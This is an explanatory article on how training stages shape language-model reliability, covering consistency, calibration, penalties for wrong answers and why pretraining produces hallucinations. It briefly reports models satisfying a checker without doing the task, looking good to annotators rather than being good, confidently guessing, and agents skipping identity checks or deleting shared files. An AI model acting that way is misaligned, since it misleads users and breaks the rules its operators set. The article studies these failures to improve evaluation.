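# How training shapes the reliability of large language models

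## The stages of training and the meaning of reliability

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its reliability is how far people can depend on it, which differs from how often it is right on average. Suppose an airline tries two models on the same 100 customer questions, and each gets 90 right. Model A gets the same ten wrong on every attempt, all about tickets from travel agents. Model B gets a different ten wrong each time. The airline can pass travel-agent questions to a person and let Model A handle the rest, but someone has to check every answer from Model B. If the airline asks each question five times, Model A answers 90 of them correctly every time. Model B does so for only about 59, if its errors are independent (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that for agents,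 which are models that act through software tools, targeted repairs and guardrails are possible when errors fall on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks but not when they vary from run to run.

Much of this depends on how developers train the model. They train it in stages, each with its own data and measure of success.

### The stages of training

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model consists of weights, often billions of numbers, that turn a sequence of tokens into a probability for each possible next token. To generate text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the calculation again.

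Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the model's predictions are. For next-token prediction over a text of N tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where x_t is the token that actually comes next and p is the probability the model gave it. A probability of 0.5 for the right token adds 0.69 to the sum and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident misses cost the most. After each batch of text the training software works out which way to move each weight to lower the loss, takes a small step and goes on to the next batch. The formula has no term for truth. If a false claim is common in the text, learning to predict it lowers the loss just as learning a fact does.

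Pretraining applies this loss to a very large collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and its general command of language. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. An explainer on fine-tuning from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whose base version may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)" because the line looks like part of an exam paper. Many developers then add midtraining, which keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. Olmo 3's midtraining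 used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and was followed by a shorter stretch of training on long documents.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also uses the next-token loss, but it trains the model on prompts paired with the responses it should give. People can write those responses, though Ettinger and colleagues took many of theirs from other open models, for a set of about 2.3 million examples. Lambert (2026), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that SFT teaches format and lays the base for following instructions. SFT rewards resemblance to the examples, so if they contain errors, the model learns to imitate them. CSET adds that the standard method gives developers no way to mark an especially bad output as one to avoid.

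Preference training uses prompts with two responses each, where a human annotator or another model has picked the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model on these choices to score responses, then adjust the language model towards responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Lambert stresses that this kind of training works on whole responses, whereas SFT works token by token, and that it mostly changes style and other qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define. Because the reward tracks approval, a response that only looks good to the annotators can score as highly as one that is good.

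In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's outputs. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a rule compares the output with a reference answer; for code, the rule can be a suite of tests. Developers supply problems and a checker but don't need worked solutions. The model generates several attempts at each problem, the program scores them, and the update makes the successful attempts more probable. Training aims to maximise the expected reward E[r(o)], where r(o) is the score of output o. This stage mainly improves performance on mathematics, programming and other work with checkable results. When the score depends only on the result, a lucky guess receives the full reward, and so does an output that satisfies the checker without doing the task.

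Training can continue after release. Businesses fine-tune models on their own records, usually by SFT on a narrow dataset. CSET mentions Brex, a credit card company that did this to generate expense memos. This training rewards the model for writing text that resembles one company's documents. The model gets better at that company's work, but it can also accidentally lose some of the developer's earlier post-training.

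Developers vary this sequence a good deal. Ettinger and colleagues trained their reasoning models by SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which describes six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), used reinforcement learning first on its largest model. The team trained five separate experts in areas such as search and tool use, merged their weights into one model, and finished with SFT to fill the remaining gaps. Both groups also included instructions or records of agents working in midtraining, so their base models had been trained on assistant-like text before post-training began. A stage's name is therefore at best a rough guide to what a model learned during it.

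### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet transfer to language-model agents. Users can ask for almost anything, the surrounding software keeps changing, and nobody has settled whether reaching the right result by an unsafe route counts as a failure. For now, the researchers use separate metrics for each of four concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

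Consistency means behaving the same way when the same task comes up again. For example, an airline agent is inconsistent if it receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice. Random sampling of tokens is an obvious cause, but outputs can vary even without it, because server load can slightly change how the arithmetic is carried out. A model's accuracy does not show how consistent it is. A model with 60% accuracy might always succeed on the same 60% of tasks, or it might have a 60% chance of succeeding on every task. More consistency is not always better, since a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is not very useful.

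Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions change in ways that should not matter. An AI travel agent that correctly books "a flight to NYC departing Friday morning" should also get the date right when a colleague writes "leaving on Friday AM". It should still work when a flight database returns the same fields in a new order, or when a search tool times out. Benchmarks usually pose each task in one wording and one environment, so a high score does not show that a model is robust.

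Predictability means that people can tell when a model is likely to be wrong, which depends largely on the confidence the model expresses. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a team that automatically blocks any change to its software when a reviewing agent reports a bug with more than 85% confidence. If the agent's 90% verdicts are right only 55% of the time, the team will block many sound changes. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that is right on 70% of questions and attaches 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people find the wrong answers. That requires a different property, called discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

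Hallucination and abstention both affect how predictable a model is. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a citation to an article that does not exist. A model abstains when it declines to answer or says it does not know. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count abstention as a success when the system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported. An accuracy score measures only whether an answer was right, so it leaves out how confident the model was and whether it was right to abstain.

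Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" in a narrow sense, to mean that failures are limited in severity. They leave out deliberate attacks and the wider question of whether a model has good values. They compare two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. In an accuracy score, each mishap counts as one failure. Safety also covers rule violations that cause no harm, such as when a customer-service agent skips an identity check and the caller turns out to be the real account holder.

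Gains in accuracy do not guarantee all four aspects of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues grant that perfect accuracy would, since a model that is always right is also consistent and can justifiably claim total confidence. But they point out that models remain well short of perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as scores rise. Even their concession may go too far, because a perfect score covers only the wordings and conditions in the test, and a model can skip an identity check and still reach the correct result.

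Pan and colleagues stay closer to the classical definition. To them, a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. They also add two dimensions for systems that act on the world or keep a memory: recoverability (whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure) and governability (whether people can audit and constrain the system over time). Both depend heavily on the logs, permissions and rollback tools around a model, so training affects them less. The other four dimensions also need specified conditions, since a model can be reliable at summarising emails and unreliable at issuing refunds.

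### Evidence that links training to behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from controlled training runs, in which researchers train two or more models that differ in one respect and compare them. To choose their SFT data, Ettinger and colleagues trained one model on a base mix of 100,000 examples and others on the same mix plus up to 100,000 examples from a single additional source. The larger mixes differed from the base in the amount of data as well as its kind, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects. The K2 Team provides two pairs of models trained on identical batches of data, which lets outsiders study size or architecture while the data stay fixed.

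The main weakness of this approach is the amount of computing it requires. Base training for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, against about nine days for post-training, and few groups can repeat that to test a single choice. Researchers test on small models and short runs instead. Small models can score no better than chance on some tasks, as Ettinger and colleagues note, and differences between them can be hard to distinguish from benchmark noise. Results also vary randomly between runs. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a study of midtraining, compared two starting points over 20 steps of reinforcement learning with a single random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run. The researchers acknowledge that such a test cannot show whether midtraining increases what reinforcement learning can add.

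Comparing checkpoints takes far less compute. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and some developers release one from each stage, so anyone can give the same test to the base model, the SFT model and the final model. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, compares 21 checkpoints, three from each of seven families. This method can show which stage a change occurred in, but it rarely identifies the decision responsible, because a stage typically changes the data, the objective and the learning rate together. The comparison can also mislead if it uses the wrong parent model. InternLM2, one of the seven families, has two public pretrained versions, one of which received additional pretraining. The SFT model descends from the version without it, so comparing the SFT model with the other version would credit SFT with differences that the extra pretraining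 may have caused.

Developers can report failures that outsiders cannot see, because only they have watched the whole training run, including the attempts that went badly. The K2 Team, for instance, reports that long training on extended tasks left its small models prone to repetitive loops, and that it used a short extra round of preference training to correct this. Such a diagnosis remains a well-informed opinion unless someone also trains a model without the suspected cause. Developers also choose which failures to publish. The K2 Team released its data, logs and checkpoints, so others can check its account. This is seldom possible for commercial models. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, could not establish whether the companies behind the models they tested had deliberately trained for particular dimensions of reliability.

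Theoretical arguments about reliability start from the training objective. The next-token loss is, on average, lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies in the text, so a perfect next-token predictor would be calibrated about which token comes next. This argument needs no experiment and holds for a model of any size, but its assumptions limit what it shows about finished models. A real model only approaches the minimum, later training stages replace the objective with another, and calibration about the next token is not the same as calibration about whether a whole answer is true. A proof can show the direction of a training objective's effect, but the size of that effect in a finished model still has to be measured. Rabanser and colleagues concede that the link between training and behaviour in deployment is not yet understood, and they want measurement and theory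 to develop together. They point out that software engineering also began with people counting defects before anyone had a formal model of how reliability grows.

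## Setting reliability targets and scoring rules

Developers usually train many variants of a model, test them, and keep the data mix, method or checkpoint with the best score. The score therefore shapes the finished model even if it never appears in a loss function. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores throughout their work, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. A team that wants a reliable model has to decide what to measure, and how heavily to penalise each kind of error, before comparing variants.

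Results from two OpenAI models show how much depends on that decision. Kalai and colleagues tested the models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. A team choosing by accuracy alone would pick o4-mini, although it makes more than three times as many errors. If each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, o4-mini scores −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) had earlier reported accuracy of 24% for o4-mini and 22% for the newer model, with error rates of 75% and 26%. The rates evidently depend on the test run, but both times the less accurate model was wrong far less often.

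### Formulas for consistency and confidence

To measure consistency, a team has to run each task several times. Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency over T tasks as

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{(2\hat{p}_1-1)^2+(2\hat{p}_2-1)^2+\dots+(2\hat{p}_T-1)^2}{T}$$

where p̂_t is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent always succeeds at two tasks and always fails at another. Its accuracy is 2/3 and its consistency is 1. A different agent succeeds at each of the three tasks two-thirds of the time. Its accuracy is also 2/3, but each task contributes (2 × 2/3 − 1)² = 1/9, so its consistency is only 0.11.

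An agent that fails every task every time also has a consistency of 1, so a consistency target makes sense only next to an accuracy target. The score also depends on the number of runs. With a single run per task, p̂_t can only be 0 or 1, so every agent looks perfectly consistent. With five runs, a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing contributes 0.2 on average, instead of the 0 it would contribute if p̂_t were exact. Accuracy also limits how low the score can go. An agent that is right 90% of the time cannot score below 0.64, but one that is right two-thirds of the time can score as low as 0.11. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but this one is not entirely independent.

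Their robustness metrics are simpler. Each is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% when someone rewords its tasks scores 0.75.

Confidence needs a different kind of formula, because each answer comes with a number between 0 and 1 that may or may not be justified. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The team sorts N answers into M bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

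$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m. The Brier score instead compares each confidence c_i with the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower values are better for both ECE and the Brier score, but the two can rank models differently. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model X reports 70% confidence every time, so its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.21. Model Y reports 95% confidence on 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 50% on the other 40, of which 16 are right. Its ECE is worse, at 0.07, because it is somewhat overconfident in both groups. But its Brier score is better, at 0.16, and anyone using Model Y would know which 40 answers to check. *Calibration as a First-Class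 Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) warns that a model can push its ECE towards zero as Model X does, by reporting its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. The Brier score does not have this weakness, because a model gets the best expected score only by reporting its true chance of being right on each question. ECE also changes with the choice of bins, which researchers seldom justify.

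The AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It depends only on the ranking, so overstating every confidence by the same amount doesn't change it.

None of these measures replaces a target for the error rate itself. As Kalai and colleagues observe, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Many users would ignore the reported confidence and act on the answer.

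Few developers publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3, and found none. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did include some. The researchers describe their review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases. Developers may also measure calibration privately, but then customers can't compare models on it.

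### How reliable recent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues applied 12 metrics to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers ran each task five times and also tried five rewordings of it. In further runs, they changed the format of the tools' data or made tools fail with a probability of 20%. At the end of a task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence.

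Their overall score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability (measured by the Brier score). It rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, much less than accuracy did. The score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest this may be because τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

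Consistency lags furthest behind. Every model had low or modest outcome consistency, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to approach a task.

The results on confidence are mixed. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where a few of the newest models were worse than their predecessors.

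Most models coped well with failing tools and rearranged data, but many lost accuracy when the researchers reworded the instructions. This is surprising because a broken tool seems like the harder problem. Recent models also broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues think this uneven progress suggests that developers have deliberately optimised calibration and safety during training, and have worked less on consistency and discrimination. That would fit the argument that models improve on what developers score. But they infer this from finished models, and other explanations are possible, such as that some kinds of reliability may be harder to train.

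The measurements have weaknesses too. The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50, so a single task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. Calibration looked much better on these 26 tasks than on all 50. An agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong, so a team should check its answer key before it tries to train away overconfidence. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one software framework per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge rule violations. They turned off random sampling where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent. Anyone who quotes their consistency figures should use the published version, because readers found a calculation error in an earlier preprint.

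They leave safety out of the overall score because a high safety score can hide rare but severe harm. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, so an agent that behaves well on 99% of tasks and does the worst possible damage on the other 1% still scores 0.99. They therefore treat safety as a hard limit that good results elsewhere cannot offset. They also want requirements to rise with autonomy. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but it is not fit to run unattended.

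### Making a wrong answer cost more than no answer

Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In OpenAI's example, a model that does not know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point if it guesses a random date.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues recommend has long been common in human exams. The grader subtracts a penalty L for each wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

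$$p-(1-p)L$$

which is above zero only when p is greater than

$$t=\frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of L = 3 for a wrong answer, for example, the threshold t is 75%. A model that is 60% likely to be right averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so it should abstain. A model that is 80% likely to be right averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 if it answers, so it should answer. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. Ordinary accuracy has no penalty (L = 0), so every guess is worth making.

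The right value of L depends on how much harm an error does, so it cannot be derived from the mathematics alone. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a false statement about how many people a lift can carry. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but do not include numbers. An airline that thinks one wrong answer about refunds cancels out the benefit of nine right ones has in effect chosen L = 9.

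Because the right penalty varies, Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to use open rubrics, which state the penalty in the question. A prompt might specify that a wrong answer loses three points, or equivalently that abstaining earns 75% of the credit. A closed rubric gives the model no information about the scoring. With an open rubric, the same model could guess freely in a quiz and hold back when the penalty for errors is high.

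Kalai and colleagues examined the scoring of ten benchmarks that appeared on four well-known leaderboards in mid-2025. Only WildBench, which uses language models to grade replies to real user requests, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, a reply that does not help the user earns 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair reply with factual errors earns 5 or 6. Ten is a small sample, and some less prominent tests accept "I don't know" as the right answer. But the ten include several that OpenAI and Google cite when they release models.

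The survey shows what the leaderboards reward, but not how much they influence any particular model. GPT-5-mini declined nearly two-thirds of the SimpleQA questions even though this lowers its accuracy, so OpenAI was evidently not choosing models by accuracy alone. Scoring is also not the only cause of hallucination, since pretraining already produces errors about facts that rarely appear in the training text.

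Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the scoring rule affects which techniques a developer would adopt. They added a simple check against hallucination to four leading models. The model answers a SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table gives each model's score without the check and then with it. "Net score" means the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which corresponds to L = 1.

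| Model | Accuracy, closed rubric | Net score, closed rubric | Net score, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers the accuracy of all four models but raises their net scores, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Most of the benefit comes from the penalty rather than from stating it, since net scores also improve under the closed rubric.

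Kalai and colleagues also report that under an open rubric the check raises accuracy by one or two percentage points even when wrong answers carry no penalty. But because abstaining makes no sense without a penalty, they changed the procedure for that condition and had the model pick the better of its two answers. So they did not show that the same check improves accuracy once the prompt states the rule.

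### Whether a stated penalty changes ordinary behaviour

Models respond to a penalty stated in the prompt. Without the extra check, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models also abstained more often each time the stated threshold rose.

But they did not abstain nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. *Why language models hallucinate*, the research paper that accompanied OpenAI's post of the same name, has a small example of the same problem. An open model was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

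A harder problem is that people almost never state a penalty when they ask a chatbot something. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and that closed rubrics are closer to real use. Their experiment changed the prompts but not the models' weights, so it cannot show whether developers who select models on open-rubric scores would get models that guess less when nobody mentions a penalty.

This may not happen automatically. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini that wrong answers carried no penalty, the two models behaved almost identically: GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and o4-mini got 20.2% right and 79.3% wrong. The researchers present this as a success for open rubrics, because GPT-5-mini's caution no longer puts it behind on accuracy. But when the prompt stated no rule, GPT-5-mini's error rate was 20.8% and o4-mini's was 76.8%, a difference that is almost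 invisible in their results under the stated rule. A developer could in principle train a model that follows every stated penalty perfectly and still guesses whenever no penalty is stated.

The direct test would be to select or train one group of models on open-rubric scores and another on plain accuracy, then compare their error rates on ordinary questions. Until someone does this, a team would be wise to score models both with open rubrics and on ordinary prompts. Open rubrics at several penalties measure whether a model can adjust its caution. Ordinary prompts, graded with a penalty suited to the intended use, measure how cautious the model is by default. Developers can also penalize confident errors in the training reward, which is a more direct intervention than changing a benchmark.

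### Current error and abstention rates

Some influential rankings have begun to penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This means L = 1, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. By September 2026, the test was one of ten in version 4.2 of the company's widely cited Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page.

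Scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero and that the best, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 13. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy and released version 1.1 in October, so newer scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

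Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. The page also gives a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

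We can estimate from these figures how the leading models respond. Carbon answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and gives a partial answer or none to a little over a third. Fable 5.1 answers 68% correctly and about 22% wrongly, and gives a partial answer or none to only about 10%. When Fable 5.1 doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

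A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion weights, had the lowest rate on the older version, 1%. It presumably declined to answer nearly every question it did not know, which for a model of that size would be most of the test. The net score guards against this because a model that declines everything scores zero.

There is little sign that developers have inflated their results by training on the published questions. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that scores on public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated, with an average difference of 0.2 points. The choice of penalty for wrong answers creates more uncertainty. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Carbon about 59. With a penalty of 1, Carbon leads by 54 to 46. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would give Carbon about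 45 points and Fable 5.1 close to zero, although either model might abstain more if the prompt stated the higher penalty.

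## Which facts pretraining can teach

A base model invents facts even if every statement in its pretraining text is true. Given "Jane Okafor was born on", it supplies a date because dates usually follow such words, even if the text never gave her birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated in a certain sense must produce invalid statements if it cannot tell them from valid ones, and for some facts the training text gives it no way to do so.

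### From recognising valid text to writing it

The argument starts with a finite set of plausible texts. The valid texts form the set V, and those with errors form the set E. |V| and |E| are the number of texts in each. The pretraining data come from a distribution p that never produces an error, so p(E) = 0. The base model is another distribution, p̂, over the same texts. Its error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E.

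Kalai and colleagues then set up a test with one question: is this output valid? Half of the test items come from p, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can take this test without extra training, by accepting a text if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejecting it otherwise. The share of items that it misjudges is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The theorem is

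$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Let T be the set of texts that the model accepts. Then δ is the absolute difference between p̂(T), the probability that the model generates a text in T, and p(T), the probability that a text drawn from the pretraining distribution is in T.

The proof handles the two kinds of misjudgement separately. An error that the model accepts has a 1/(2|E|) chance of being the test item, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. These mistakes therefore add at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the test error rate.

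The other kind of mistake is to reject a valid text. Suppose the model rejects a share q of the pretraining distribution, which adds q/2 to err_iiv. The model must then generate rejected texts at least q − δ of the time. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The other rejected texts it generates must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

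As a toy example, suppose the only subject is Jane's birthday, and there are 365 possible dates. The right date and "I don't know" both count as valid, and the other 364 dates are wrong, so |V| = 2 and |E| = 364. The pretraining distribution always gives the right date.

| Model | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every date the same probability | 0.5 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
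| Has memorised the right date | 0 | 0 | below 0 | 0 |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | below 0 | 0 |

A bound below zero is uninformative. The third model has learned as little as the first, but it avoids errors by being badly calibrated. It constantly produces a text that never occurs in the pretraining distribution.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model generates its accepted texts too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by a number slightly above 1 and rescaling the rest would lower its loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the slope of the loss with respect to this multiplier, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end pretraining with a small δ.

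### The share of facts seen once

The general bound becomes more useful for what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others, so no pattern helps. Let N be the number of training examples, and let sr (the singleton rate) be the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

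$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. The middle terms shrink when there are many possible wrong answers and many training examples. What remains is that the hallucination rate is at least about the share of facts seen exactly once.

This result is based on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has made 100 sightings, and 20 of them were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of training facts seen only once estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that the training data doesn't contain.

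The training data contain no information about the answers for those missing facts. In their supplementary proof, Kalai and colleagues can therefore treat each missing answer as if it were drawn after training, since this doesn't change the data the model learns from. The validity test is a coin flip on these questions, so they contribute half their share to err_iiv. The general bound multiplies err_iiv by 2, which restores the full share.

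So if 20% of the birthday facts in the pretraining data appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The formula's correction terms lower this minimum to about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. The guaranteed errors are on birthdays that never appear in the data. Birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing, and an ideal learner would remember every birthday it saw once. Real models often don't, so their error rates can be much higher than the bound.

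Country capitals are the opposite case. Practically every capital appears many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is near zero and the bound does not force a model to make errors. Models rarely get capitals wrong. But a low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy. References to books and articles tend to appear in several places, such as publishers' sites and other papers' reference lists, yet models are known for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

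The deliberately simplified setting assumes error-free text, a single way to write each fact, and test questions drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text contains mistakes or states facts in several ways. But real facts also have patterns that can help a model guess better than chance. For example, a person's name gives some clue to their birthplace.

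Controlled simulations support the general relationship. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. To test the role of calibration, they gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus. This made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucination rate.

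### Why a finished model can avoid these errors

The bound applies to models that remain calibrated to their pretraining data, and later training can undo that calibration. In the 2025 version of the paper, OpenAI gives a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer whatever they cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would predict ordinary text very poorly.

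Adding more admissions of ignorance to the pretraining text does not solve the problem, because the theorem already allows for them. A calibrated base model learns how often people decline to answer a given kind of question, which has little to do with which answers are missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues construct a learner that memorises every answer it sees, declines other questions exactly as often as people do in the text, and guesses the rest of the time. Its error rate is still close to the singleton rate. To do better, a model has to abstain specifically when it lacks the answer. Post-training can teach this, and penalties for wrong answers can encourage it.

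### How often a fact must appear

Real models usually need to see a fact more than once to learn it, although the theorem treats one appearance as enough. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how accuracy depends on the number of relevant documents in the pretraining data. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They did this for two sets of trivia questions and several large text collections, then tested models trained on those collections. The largest model, BLOOM-176B, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

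The count of relevant documents is crude. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only a third of the documents contained enough information to give the answer. Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia page did best on them. As a more direct test, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights, then trained it again from scratch without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, which neither model could answer well. The second run had about 30% less text, which would have lowered its accuracy somewhat anyway, but the pattern makes a causal link between relevant documents and accuracy likely.

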